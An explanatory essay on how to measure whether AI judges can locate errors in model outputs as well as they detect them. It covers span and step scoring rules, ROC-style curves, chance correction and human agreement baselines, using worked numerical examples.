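# Can AI judges locate errors as well as they detect them?

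## Detecting an error and locating it

An AI judge is a language model that assesses work by another model or a person. Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers now use judges to compare models, filter training data and supply reward signals during training (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*). A judge can be right that a piece of work contains a mistake but wrong about where it is.

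Take a shop that sells notebooks at $4 each and gives 25% off any order of ten or more. Someone asks a model what twelve notebooks cost, and the model answers in three steps:

> Step 1. Twelve notebooks at $4 each come to $48.
>
> Step 2. The order qualifies for the discount, and 25% of $48 is $14.
>
> Step 3. The order therefore costs $48 − $14 = $34.

A judge could return a verdict (the answer is flawed), a location (step 2, or more narrowly the "$14"), an explanation (a quarter of 48 is 12) or a correction (the order costs $36). Any of these can come without the others. A judge might work out that the price should be $36 and never look for the step that went wrong. It might also pick out step 2 for a bad reason, such as thinking that twelve notebooks are too few for the discount. Human annotators sometimes supply all four. For *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual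 LLM Evaluation* (2026), professional translators marked the wrong words, labelled each error's kind and severity, wrote a corrected translation and could add a comment. *ReFACT* (2025), a benchmark of scientific misstatements, treats judging, locating and correcting as separate tasks.

The verdict is the judge's overall statement of whether the work is flawed, or a score for its quality. Detection means giving the right verdict on whether the work contains an error, and localization means identifying the part that is wrong. A judge that calls the notebook answer flawed but blames step 3 has detected the error and failed to locate it, because step 3 correctly subtracts the numbers from earlier steps. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) test judges on physics solutions. The judge fills in one field for whether the solution has an error and another for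 the first wrong step, and the researchers score the two separately. *C2-Faith* (2026) does the same for chains of reasoning. The detection-localization gap is the difference between the two scores on the same items.

### What goes into a judge and what comes out

You et al. write the simplest kind of judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work being judged, C is whatever else the prompt contains, and ŷ is the result. C may be little more than the original question. For a translation it usually includes the source text, and for a summary, the document being summarized. It may also include a grading rubric or a reference answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a reference answer especially for factual tasks where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable.

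With a reference answer, however, a judge can detect an error without checking the steps. If its prompt includes "$36", the judge can call the notebook answer flawed by comparing two numbers, but that comparison doesn't show whether the error is in step 2 or step 3. Yeadon and colleagues therefore show judges the same solutions with no reference answer, with one labeled unverified, and with one labeled correct.

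A judge may be unable to locate an error because its prompt leaves out the information it needs. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools), the judge receives the task, the agent's output, a log of the changes the agent made and one grading criterion, but not the transcript of the agent's work. The judge can therefore decide whether the agent met the criterion, but it can't identify the turn at which the error occurred.

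Some judges can also gather evidence beyond their prompt by running the program, opening the files or looking up a document before deciding, an arrangement that You and colleagues call Agent-as-a-Judge. The extra evidence may help more with detecting an error than with locating it, because a failed test run is a strong sign that a program is faulty but may not show which line is at fault.

AI judges commonly output a score for one answer, a preference between two answers, or a critique, which is a written statement of what is wrong with the work and why. Neither a score nor a preference gives the location of an error. A critique may give one, but "The arithmetic is off somewhere" is also a critique, though a less useful one. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic at OpenAI that attaches each comment to a quotation from the answer under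 review, so every comment has a location.

### The units of location

Researchers express location in characters, sentences, reasoning steps, lines of code or turns in a transcript, depending on the material.

A span is a continuous stretch of text marked as an error. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) defines each annotation as a start index, an end index, a category from a fixed list and, optionally, a reason. In the clause "25% of $48 is $14", the span "$14" runs from character 15 to character 17. Another annotator might reasonably mark the whole clause, so scorers need rules for spans that only partly overlap. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) lists such ambiguous boundaries among the standing problems of span benchmarks. If a translator drops a sentence, the translation contains nothing to mark, so *Error Span Annotation* (2024), a protocol for human evaluators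 of translation, provides a special tag for missing content.

Huang and Lane derive sentence labels from their spans, counting a sentence as wrong if any marked span overlaps it. Sentence labels locate errors less precisely than spans do, but two annotators who disagree about where a span starts will often still agree on the sentence.

For mathematical reasoning, the usual unit is the step. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asks the judge for the first wrong step, or for −1 if every step is right. Steps are numbered from zero, so the right response to the notebook answer would be 1. The judge reports only the earliest error because it is unclear whether the steps after it count as correct. In the notebook answer, for example, step 3 is a valid subtraction of a wrong number. The step boundaries are partly the researchers' own, because models divide their text irregularly,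 some into fragments and some into long paragraphs. The team therefore had a language model re-divide the solutions into logically complete steps before the annotators began.

When judging code, the AI typically sees numbered source lines and names those most likely to be at fault, as in *Improving Debugging in Verification-Aware Languages Through Automated Fault Localization* (2026). Other systems identify only the function or file. Rozanov (2026), in *Multi-task LLMs for Bug Classification*, considers the faulty line harder to identify but more useful for debugging.

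An agent transcript consists of turns, each recording one agent's output. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, look for the earliest turn whose error caused the final failure. When several agents work as a team, a judge can also give the coarser answer of which agent was responsible. Yeadon and colleagues instead record the first false step whether or not it affected the outcome, because deciding which step did the damage would require a second, less reliable judgement. An early slip that the agent later repaired would count as an error under their rule but not under failure attribution. A more important difference for comparing detection with localization is that every transcript in the failure-attribution task comes from a run already known to have failed. The judge never has to decide whether there is an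 error, so the task measures only localization.

### Injected and natural errors

To score a location, a researcher has to know where the error really is, and one way to know is to insert it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) did this in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, a study of human readers that needed flawed reasoning in several formats. Natural mistakes would have been hard to control across the formats, so the researchers edited a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, into each of a set of correct traces and checked every edit by hand. The positions of these injected errors are known in advance, and the correct original remains available for comparison. This makes them well suited to controlled questions, such as whether judges find early errors more easily than late ones when everything else is held fixed.

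An injected error may not resemble a real one, because the edit can leave the answer inconsistent. Suppose someone takes a correct version of the notebook answer and changes $12 to $14 in step 2 but leaves step 3 alone. Step 3 then still subtracts 12, and a judge can notice the mismatch without working out any percentage. A model that makes the mistake itself will usually carry the $14 into step 3. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, suggests a similar contrast in hardware code, where a swapped operator changes one visible token but a model's own bug sits inside code that the model generated to look right. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, go further and say that artificial mistakes cannot test error detection in realistic settings.

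That seems too strong, since injection can also produce harder items. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and asked them to confirm that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. The natural bugs in the same project were typically easier for people to spot, because a person had already spotted them.

An edit meant to insert an error does not always create one. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) inserted mistakes into research papers, filtered out edits that looked like typos or did no harm, and then audited 40 of the remaining edits by hand. The audit classed 33 as valid errors, 2 as no error and 5 as ambiguous. If a judge correctly finds no error in one of those 2 edits, the benchmark still marks it wrong.

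Natural errors, which a model or a person makes unprompted, show how a judge handles mistakes that actually occur, or at least the mistakes of the particular models that wrote the test items. But people have to find these errors, which can take a lot of work. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours labelling solutions to difficult problems step by step. Experts also disagree. In the pilot for the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, annotators agreed far more often on whether a solution contained an error than on which step it was in. For ProcessBench, three experts had to reach the same answer, with up to two more called in if the first three did not, and the team discarded about 30% of the solutions for lack of agreement. *LSR-Ben* (2026), which covers logical and scientific reasoning, lost about 15% overall, mostly by a similar procedure. The remaining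 errors are probably easier to place than those a judge would meet in use, because this filtering removes errors whose position is debatable.

Some researchers use both kinds of test set. *OptArgus* (2026), a system that checks optimization models written by AI, uses a set with injected errors to test exact localization and a set of 6,292 natural model outputs for realism. Its developers did not give every natural output exact labels, arguing that this would have cost much more and been less reliable, partly because one early modelling mistake produces several later symptoms that look like separate errors.

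### Precision, recall and false alarms

Suppose a judge reads 100 answers, of which 40 contain an error and 60 do not.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| 40 flawed answers | 30 | 10 |
| 60 error-free answers | 6 | 54 |

Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are flawed: 30 of 36, or 83%. Recall is the share of flawed answers that the judge flags: 30 of 40, or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

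F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 0.79 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a judge cannot make up for poor precision with perfect recall. The false alarm rate is the share of error-free answers that the judge flags: 6 of 60, or 10%.

A judge that flags everything has a recall of 100%, and it would look perfect on a test made up entirely of flawed answers. But it also flags all 60 error-free answers, a false alarm rate of 100%. Precision can mislead too, because it depends on how common errors are. If the original judge read 1,000 answers with the same 40 flawed ones among them, it would still catch 30 and flag 10% of the error-free answers, but that 10% would now be 96 answers. Precision would fall to 24% even though the judge had not changed.

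The same measures apply to error spans within a single text. If annotators mark four errors in a translation and the judge marks five spans, three of which match, precision is 60%, recall 75% and F1 0.67. Kasner and colleagues point out that F1 over spans gives a judge no credit for leaving an error-free text unmarked, so F1 alone does not measure how well a judge handles such texts.

Metric names vary between papers, sometimes confusingly. Mahmud's "false rejection rate" is the false alarm rate, while FAR in the same paper stands for "false acceptance rate", the share of bugs that the judge misses. The "F1" in ProcessBench is the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on flawed solutions, where it must name the right step, and its accuracy on error-free solutions.

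### Who needs a location

A verdict on whether a piece of work contains an error is enough for someone who only has to keep or discard it, such as a developer filtering training data or an engineer deciding which hardware modules are worth a resource-intensive simulation. Someone who has to repair the work also needs to know where the error is. Huang and Lane mention editors, who can keep the sound parts of a text and fix the rest, and training methods that can use a signal about particular words. Often the same user needs a verdict first and then a location. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), for example, describes a pipeline that picks out programs that are probably wrong and then ranks the suspect lines within them.

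Locating errors matters for a different reason to people who supervise work they could not have done themselves. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI work that people cannot reliably check unaided. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues framed the problem in 2016 as using limited human oversight effectively in training, and Bowman and colleagues framed it in 2022 as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) gives two practical reasons why ordinary supervision is not enough: an agent can act faster than a person can review, and it can work outside the reviewer's expertise. Proposals include debate between models, step-by-step supervision of reasoning, and AI judges. If a judge only calls a forty-step derivation flawed, a supervisor who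 cannot follow the derivation cannot tell whether the judge is right. If the judge points to step 17, the supervisor may be able to check that step.

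## How detection and localization are scored

Suppose a judge reads 200 12-step solutions to mathematics problems, of which 100 are flawed and 100 are clean. It flags 90 of the flawed solutions and 40 of the clean ones, and in each solution it flags, it identifies one step as the first wrong one. It identifies the right step in 60 of the flawed solutions.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
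| Detection rate | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Balanced accuracy | (90% + 60%) / 2 | 75% |
| Exact localization | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Localization given detection | 60 / 90 | 67% |
| Share of all flags that name a real error | 60 / 130 | 46% |
| Localization by guessing a step | 1 / 12 | 8% |

Subtracting 60% from 90% gives a detection-localization gap of 30 points. But the detection rate ignores the 40 false alarms. Balanced accuracy accounts for them by averaging the judge's accuracy on flawed solutions with its accuracy on clean ones, so a judge that flagged everything would get only 50%. Plain accuracy is a poor substitute when errors are rare. Metz, Starr and Lusted (1976), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Detection Performance in Medicine*, warned that if 5% of patients have a disease, a test that labels everyone healthy is 95% accurate.

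The detection and localization scores can be compared fairly only if they cover the same solutions. If only the verdict counts, the judge is right on 150 of the 200 solutions (90 flawed and 60 clean), or 75%. If the judge must also name the right step in each flawed solution, it is right on 120, or 60%. The gap is now 15 points because the same 30 solutions as before are divided by 200 instead of 100.

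Localization given detection measures only how often the judge points to the right step when it rightly flags a solution. A judge can score well on this by flagging only obvious errors. If it flagged just the 20 most blatant errors and located 19 of them, it would score 95%, so the score needs to be reported with the detection rate. The 46% matters more to someone using the judge, who can't tell which flags are right. Like precision, that figure falls when errors are rarer.

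### Correcting for guesses

A coin flip gets half of the verdicts right on average, but a random choice of step is right only once in 12. A common correction rescales a score so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1:

corrected score = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

The judge's chance-corrected score is (0.75 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.50 for detection and (0.67 − 0.08) / 0.92 = 0.64 for localization given detection. Its raw score was higher for detection, but after the correction the judge looks better at locating errors than at detecting them.

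That conclusion depends on how the judge is assumed to guess. The one-in-12 chance level is correct only if errors are equally likely at every step, but Zheng and colleagues found that a large share of the first errors in ProcessBench fall in the early steps. Suppose 30% of the invented errors were in step 3. A judge could then locate 30% of them by always naming step 3, and the corrected localization score would fall to 0.52, about level with detection. Guessing is also easier on short solutions. The flawed solutions to grade-school problems in ProcessBench average 5.3 steps, so a random step would be right about one time in five. The chance level for verdicts also depends on the test format. If credit requires the right verdict on both a flawed solution and its corrected version, flipping a coin earns 25%.

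### Step-level F1

The step-level F1 in ProcessBench is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, with A(flawed) counting only the solutions where the judge names the right step:

F1 = 2 × A(flawed) × A(clean) / (A(flawed) + A(clean)).

Zheng and colleagues chose the harmonic mean to balance being too critical against failing to find errors. A judge that flags every solution, or passes every one, scores zero.

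The invented judge scores 60% on both halves, so its step-level F1 is 60%. If it didn't have to identify the right step, it would score 90% and 60%, with a harmonic mean of 72%, so the gap is 12 points. Judges with different strengths can also get the same F1. One that never raised a false alarm but located only 43% of the errors would also score 60%.

The harmonic mean, F1, weights accuracy on flawed and clean solutions equally, however many there are of each. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) therefore also reports an arithmetic mean weighted by the number of solutions. On the hardest part of ProcessBench, which has 759 flawed solutions and 241 clean ones, a judge that flagged every solution and located the error in 60% of the flawed ones would score 46% by the weighted mean and zero by F1.

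### Matching marked spans

A step-level answer is scored by whether the judge named the right step, but scoring spans requires first matching the judge's spans to the annotators'. Suppose the annotators marked two errors in a solution, one 10 characters long and the other 5. The judge marks three spans. The first is 20 characters long and covers the whole of the longer error, the second matches the shorter error exactly, and the third is 10 characters long and overlaps neither error.

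*Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza, 2026) compares several ways to score such marks. Ŝ is the set of the judge's spans, S is the set of the annotators' spans, and M is a set of matched pairs (ŝ, s) in which no span appears twice. |Ŝ|, |S| and |M| are the sizes of these sets, |ŝ| and |s| are the lengths of two spans in characters, and |ŝ ∩ s| is the number of characters they share.

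- **Exact match** pairs two spans only if they start and end at the same characters. Precision is |M| / |Ŝ| and recall is |M| / |S|.
- **Any-overlap match** uses the same two fractions, but pairs spans that share at least one character.
- **Partial overlap with partial credit** also pairs spans that share a character, but each pair earns only the fraction that overlaps. Precision is the sum of |ŝ ∩ s| / |ŝ| over the matched pairs, divided by |Ŝ|. Recall is the sum of |ŝ ∩ s| / |s|, divided by |S|.

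Where several pairings are possible, the scorer takes the one with the highest F1.

Another method counts characters instead of using the pairing. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) used a version of it for the 2025 competition at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation (*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). Their version gave half credit for a mark with the wrong severity. Leaving severity aside, the four methods score the invented marks as follows.

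| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 33% | 50% | 0.40 |
| Character counts | 43% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Partial credit | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Any overlap | 67% | 100% | 0.80 |

Perrella and colleagues object to counting characters because it gives long errors more weight than short ones. The annotation schemes that supply the correct answers mark an error's seriousness with a severity label, regardless of its length.

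The researchers then tested the rules by deliberately degrading the output of real judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235b and gpt-oss 120b marked errors in translations from the 2022 to 2024 WMT test sets, and the researchers lengthened each mark at both ends by more and more characters. Longer marks locate errors less precisely, so a sound rule should lower the score, as partial credit did. Exact-match scores fell almost to zero after a few extra characters, which seems too harsh given how often people disagree about boundaries. Any-overlap scores rose, because a longer mark is more likely to touch an error. In the invented solution, a single mark over the entire text would get an any-overlap F1 of 0.67, higher than the judge's real marks get under exact match.

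Requiring each span to have only one partner is more debatable. Suppose annotators mark "The", "quick" and "fox" as three errors in "The quick brown fox jumps", and a judge marks "The quick" and "fox". With one partner per span, recall under partial credit is 2/3, because "The" has no partner. WMT's 2019 rule let one mark match several errors, which would give a recall of 1. Perrella and colleagues prefer a single partner because their annotation scheme counts errors as well as locating them, but they concede that the choice depends on the purpose. "The quick" is surely as good as two separate marks for someone who only wants to know where to look.

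### Averaging over many texts

Macro-averaging computes F1 for each text and takes the mean, so with N texts the result is (F₁ + … + F_N) / N. Micro-averaging pools the spans of all texts as if they came from one long document, and then computes precision and recall once. For exact and any-overlap matching,

precision = Σ|Mᵢ| / Σ|Ŝᵢ| and recall = Σ|Mᵢ| / Σ|Sᵢ|,

where i runs over the texts. For partial credit, the pooled precision is the average credit over all the judge's spans, and the pooled recall is the average over all the annotators' spans.

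Clean texts affect the two averages differently. When a text has no errors, the usual convention gives the judge an F1 of 1 if it marks nothing and 0 if it marks something. If each named step in the 200 solutions counts as one span, the invented judge has a macro-average of 0.60, from 60 located errors and 60 clean solutions left alone. Its micro-average is 0.52, from a precision of 46% and a recall of 60%. A judge that never reported anything would get 0 by micro-averaging but 0.50 by macro-averaging. With 200 clean solutions instead of 100, its macro-average would rise to 0.67, higher than the invented judge's, which would still be 0.60.

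In *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, Štulc and Drchal (2026) use two datasets in which about half of the texts contain nothing to mark. On these datasets, a per-text F1 gives about 50% to a model that never returns a usable span, so they pool their counts across texts. In the translation test sets that Perrella and colleagues list, between 19% and 77% of translations have no marked error.

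Perrella and colleagues tested micro- and macro-averaging by deleting the judges' marks at random. A judge that reports fewer of the errors it found is less useful, so its score should fall. The micro-average fell as more marks were deleted, but the macro-average rose. The macro-average rose further when the researchers instead deleted marks wherever a judge had marked only one error. On the 2025 competition data, an entry called AutoLQA41 found about 6% of the errors and came last of 13 under partial credit with micro-averaging. With macro-averaging it came first, while Qwen3 235b dropped from first to tenth.

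Perrella and colleagues recommend partial credit with micro-averaging, which seems right for ranking judges by how well they mark errors. But it doesn't settle how to measure the gap between detection and localization. Micro-averaging pools errors across translations, so one translation with twenty errors counts as much as twenty translations with one error each, whereas a detection rate counts each translation once. To compare the two, a researcher could check, for each flawed translation, whether the judge flagged it and whether at least one of the judge's marks matched a real error.

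### Curves that score detection and location together

Radiologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s. Metz and colleagues pointed out that a reader can miss a tumour, mistake a harmless shadow elsewhere for one, and still get credit for calling the image abnormal.

Researchers usually scored detection with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The reader rates their confidence that each image contains a lesion, and the researcher counts every rating above some threshold as a flag. Moving the threshold from strict to lax produces the points of the curve, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical. The curve separates skill from willingness to flag, so it helps show whether a judge that catches more errors but also raises more false alarms is more skilled or just has a laxer threshold.

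The localization ROC (LROC) curve has the same horizontal axis as the ROC curve, but its vertical axis counts a flawed case only if the reader both flags it and points to the right place. At a false alarm rate of 40%, the invented judge is at 90% on the ROC curve and 60% on the LROC curve. Suppose that at a stricter threshold it raised false alarms on 10% of clean solutions, detected 65% of errors and located 50%. The same judge's gap between detection and localization would then be 15 points instead of 30. So two judges' gaps are comparable only at the same false alarm rate, or along the whole curve. The areas under the two curves aren't directly comparable either, because for 12-step solutions a judge that guesses both the verdict and the location gets an area of 50% under the ROC curve and about 4% under the LROC curve.

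LROC is still in use. In *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task* (Lin and Gifford, 2026), four people rated simulated scans and marked the lesion with a mouse.

How well a reader locates lesions may be partly predictable from how well they detect them. Starr, Metz and colleagues (1975), in *Visual detection and localization of radiographic images*, predicted localization performance from the ordinary ROC curve and confirmed the prediction by experiment. Swensson (1996), in *Unified measurement of observer performance in detecting and localizing target objects*, built a general model in which the reader bases both the verdict and the chosen location on whatever looks most suspicious in the image. The model assumes that a real target doesn't make anything else look more or less suspicious.

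Those assumptions give a rough range for how often the invented judge should locate the error exactly, if suspicions are also independent. In 40% of clean solutions, at least one correct step looks suspicious enough to flag. The judge passes a flawed solution only if no correct step looks suspicious, which happens 60% of the time, and the real error doesn't look suspicious either. It passes 10% of flawed solutions, so the real error must go unnoticed in about 17% of them (0.10 / 0.60) and look suspicious in the other 83%. In 50% of flawed solutions (0.83 × 0.60), the error is the only suspicious step, so the judge flags it. In another 33%, a correct step also looks suspicious, and the judge could flag either one. Exact localization should therefore be between 50% and 83%, and the judge's 60% falls within that range. In about 7 of its 30 misplaced flags, the judge would be right that the solution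 is flawed without having noticed the real error.

Localization below 50% would suggest that the judge reached some verdicts without locating the error, perhaps because the final answer looked implausible. It could also mean that the assumptions don't hold. They are doubtful for chains of reasoning, because a wrong number in step 4 can make steps 5 and 6 look wrong too.

An LROC reader marks only one place per image. The free-response ROC (FROC) curve allows any number of marks, each with its own rating. It plots the share of all lesions that the reader located (vertical axis) against the number of false marks per case (horizontal axis), which can exceed 1. As the rating threshold falls, each correct mark moves the curve up by 1 / (number of lesions) and each false mark moves it right by 1 / (number of cases). The invented judge located 60 of 100 errors and made 70 false marks, 30 in flawed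 solutions and 40 in clean ones, so its point is at 60% of errors located and 0.35 false marks per solution.

An ordinary FROC curve gives more weight to patients with more lesions, much as a micro-average gives more weight to texts with more errors. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* uses a variant that gives every patient with nodules the same total weight. Unlike macro-averaged F1, this variant doesn't reward reporting nothing, because false alarms are plotted on a separate axis and patients without nodules don't count toward the share of nodules located.

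The number of marks a reader makes also depends on incentives. *The FROC paradigm and visual search*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of someone looking for the sun behind complete cloud cover. A sensible observer marks nothing if a correct mark earns a dollar and a false one costs a dollar, but fills the sky with marks if false ones are free. An AI judge's instructions could have a similar effect, so researchers who compare judges should tell them all the same thing about the penalty for a false mark.

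### When the right location is unclear

A good judge can lose points because the answer key is too narrow. If the key for the notebook example lists only "$14" and the judge marks the whole clause, "25% of $48 is $14", it gets zero under exact match and 0.30 under partial credit, even though the longer span is just as useful for correcting the answer. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* attributes the low agreement between AI and professional annotators partly to different choices of boundaries and partly to disagreement over what counts as an error.

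Some errors have more than one reasonable location. If step 3 of a solution says that x is positive and step 7 uses x = −2, the mistake could be in either step. If a solution omits the case n = 0, the error is in the step that divides the cases, or perhaps in the step that claims to have covered them all. Suppose 20 of the 100 flawed solutions have two equally defensible locations, and the answer key lists only one. A judge that correctly identified every error would be expected to score only about 90% on localization, while its detection score would be unaffected.

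One remedy is to list every acceptable step in the answer key, and another is to accept flags one step away from a listed step. If 15 of the invented judge's 30 misplaced flags were one step off, the second remedy would raise its localization from 60% to 75%, but it would also raise the success rate of guessing from 8% to about 24%.

Radiologists make this choice when they set an acceptance radius, the distance within which a mark counts as a hit. *FROC Curves Without Arbitrary Scoring of Marks* calls the radius inherently arbitrary and says the resulting curve is therefore arbitrary too. *The FROC paradigm and visual search* treats "close enough" as a clinical decision, since a radiologist and a surgeon don't have to agree on the exact centre of a lesion to treat it. By the same reasoning, a nearby step may be close enough for a mathematician who will read the whole passage, but not for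 a program that automatically rewrites the named step.

Scores can also fall because a judge reports a location badly. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B for the wrong words and their character positions. For every model, at least 80% of the positions did not match the words the model had quoted. The researchers instead used the first place where the quoted words appeared in the text, which will sometimes be wrong when a phrase is repeated. Quotations can also be wrong. When Štulc and Drchal asked models to copy out some context for each span, 8.5% of the spans came with context that did not appear in the input. If taken at face value, these answers would count as localization failures even where the model had picked out the right error.

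### Human agreement as a reference point

Whether 60% is a poor score depends partly on how often two competent people would choose the same place. Researchers can measure this by treating one person's marks as the truth and scoring another person's by the rule they use for the judge. Suppose a second expert flags 95 of the 100 flawed solutions and names the same step as the key in 80. The expert's gap between detection and localization would be 15 points, half the judge's 30-point gap. The judge would be 5 points behind the expert on detection and 20 behind on localization.

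People often disagree about where errors are. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of people marked errors in the same summaries, and their marks matched with an F1 of about 0.28 to 0.34 when any overlap counted. When the type of error also had to match, F1 fell to 0.11 to 0.20. A model that scored 0.30 on the first measure would agree with one group about as well as the other group did, even though 0.30 looks very poor beside a detection rate of 90%. Agreement is somewhat higher for translation, where Almaghout and colleagues found a human F1 of 0.51 for overlapping spans.

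The experts who labelled ProcessBench also agreed less about flawed solutions than about clean ones. Among the solutions that stayed in the benchmark, the first three experts agreed on 80% to 96% of the clean ones, depending on problem difficulty. They agreed on 48% to 67% of the flawed ones, where agreement meant choosing the same step. Agreement must have been lower still before the team discarded the disputed solutions.

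The quality of a human reference depends on how researchers collect it. The WMT25 organizers gathered two sets of annotations for many translations so that one set could be treated as a judge's output. Perrella and colleagues did not use those sets as a human baseline because nothing guaranteed that two different people had produced them, and a person who annotates the same translation twice will probably agree with themselves more than with a colleague. They instead used older test sets in which three different people had annotated each translation.

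Agreement has to be measured the same way for verdicts and locations. For quality scores, Almaghout and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For spans they report F1, which doesn't correct for chance. Annotators with an alpha of 0.4 for quality and an F1 of 0.4 for location therefore don't necessarily agree equally well on both.

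A judge could score above the level of human agreement, however, because marks that reflected the consensus of many experts could match each expert more often than the experts match one another. A judge might also find a real error that every annotator missed, and all of these scoring rules would count it as a false alarm.

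## Why the two abilities can differ

Even under a fair scoring rule, a judge can be better at detecting errors than at locating them, or the other way round. One reason is that a judge can use evidence from the whole document to decide whether it contains an error, but needs evidence about a particular part to say where the error is.

### Many weak signs

Suppose a judge gives each of the 100 segments in a translation a suspicion score. The scores average 0 for sound segments and 0.8 for flawed ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The two groups overlap so much that a randomly chosen flawed segment scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one only about 71% of the time. This probability equals the area under the ROC curve (AUC).

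Now suppose that 25 of the segments are flawed and the judge adds up all 100 scores. The total averages 25 × 0.8 = 20 for this kind of translation and 0 for a clean one. If the scores vary independently, high and low ones partly cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of only √100 = 10. Flawed and clean translations are therefore two standard deviations apart (d′ = 2), and the flawed one has the higher total about 92% of the time. With k flawed segments among n and a shift of δ, the general formula is

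d′ = kδ / √n.

The judge would still be poor at picking out the flawed segments. If it marked every segment scoring above 0.4, halfway between the two averages, it would catch about 16 of the 25 flawed segments but also mark about 26 of the 75 sound ones. It would do better if it had to name only one error, because the segment with the highest score is flawed about 70% of the time.

With a single flawed segment among the 100, d′ drops to 0.08 and the total is almost useless. The judge then has to pick out the flawed segment to detect the error, which also locates it. So adding up weak signs could explain a gap between detection and location on translations with many small faults, but not on solutions with one wrong step.

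Statisticians have worked out when signals are detectable but not identifiable. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, consider n independent scores, of which a fraction n^(−β) have an upward shift of √(2r log n). A larger β means rarer signals, and a larger r means stronger ones. For very large n, some test can reliably tell whether there are any signals if r is above the detection boundary, and no test can if r is below it:

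ρ*(β) = β − 1/2 for 1/2 < β ≤ 3/4

ρ*(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))² for 3/4 < β < 1.

Ingster had already discovered this boundary, according to *Signal Identification for Rare and Weak Features* (2011). Donoho and Jin showed that a test called higher criticism reaches it without requiring the values of β or r. Signals must be stronger to be identified than to be detected. According to Jin and Ke's *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (2014), if r lies between ρ*(β) and β, a test can almost always detect the signals, but any method of identifying them makes about as many mistakes as there are signals. When r exceeds β, a method can identify most of them.

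Jin and Ke set the boundary to 0 when β is below 1/2. The invented translation has β ≈ 0.30 and r ≈ 0.07, so it falls in the region where errors can be detected but not identified. However, the result is for very large n, and the translation has only 100 segments.

One of Donoho and Jin's simulations is closer to that limit. It has a million scores, of which 1,000 are signals, shifted up by about 2.04. Chance alone would put about 23 scores above 4.08, and the signals raise the expected number to about 43. That surplus of more than four standard deviations is strong evidence that signals are present. But only about half of the 43 scores are signals, and the other 980 or so signals are mixed in with the scores below 4.08.

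When signals are very rare (β above 3/4), a test that uses only the highest score detects them as well as any test can in the limit. A judge that detected errors this way could usually point to at least one of them.

### Turning a detector into a locator

A good detector can sometimes locate errors if we run it on parts of the problem. Computer scientists call this a search-to-decision reduction. Hadzilacos (2025), in *Decision, search, and optimization problems; self reducibility*, explains it with logical formulas whose variables can be true or false. Suppose a program reports only whether some choice of values makes a formula true. If such values exist, we can find them by setting the first variable to false and running the program again. If the formula can still come out true, we keep that value, and otherwise we set the variable to true. Repeating this for each variable produces a complete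 solution from yes-or-no answers.

The trick works for every NP-complete problem (the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check), but perhaps not for factoring. Hadzilacos notes that a fast test shows whether a number is prime, but nobody knows a comparably fast way to find the factors of one that isn't. In *The Complexity of Decision Versus Search*, Bellare and Goldwasser (1991) constructed a problem whose solutions are easy to check but for which the trick fails, if an unproven but natural assumption holds. Similarly, mathematicians sometimes know that a theorem is false, and so that its supposed proof has a flaw, but can't find the flaw.

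For a chain of reasoning, each question can be about a prefix, meaning all the steps up to some point. Suppose a 16-step solution contains an error. We first ask the judge whether the first 8 steps contain one. If they do, we ask about the first 4, and if not, the first 12. Each answer halves the range, so four questions are enough to find the first wrong step. If that is step 11, a perfect judge will call the first 8 steps clean, the first 12 flawed, the first 10 clean and the first 11 flawed.

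If each answer is right 90% of the time and mistakes are independent, all four will be right 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. A judge that is 90% accurate at detection would therefore locate only 66% of errors this way. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises the accuracy per question to 97.2% and localization to 0.972⁴ = 89%, but it takes 12 questions instead of four. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) gives a lower bound which implies that, when 10% of answers are wrong, any reliable search through a long list needs at least about 1.9 times as many questions as one with perfect answers.

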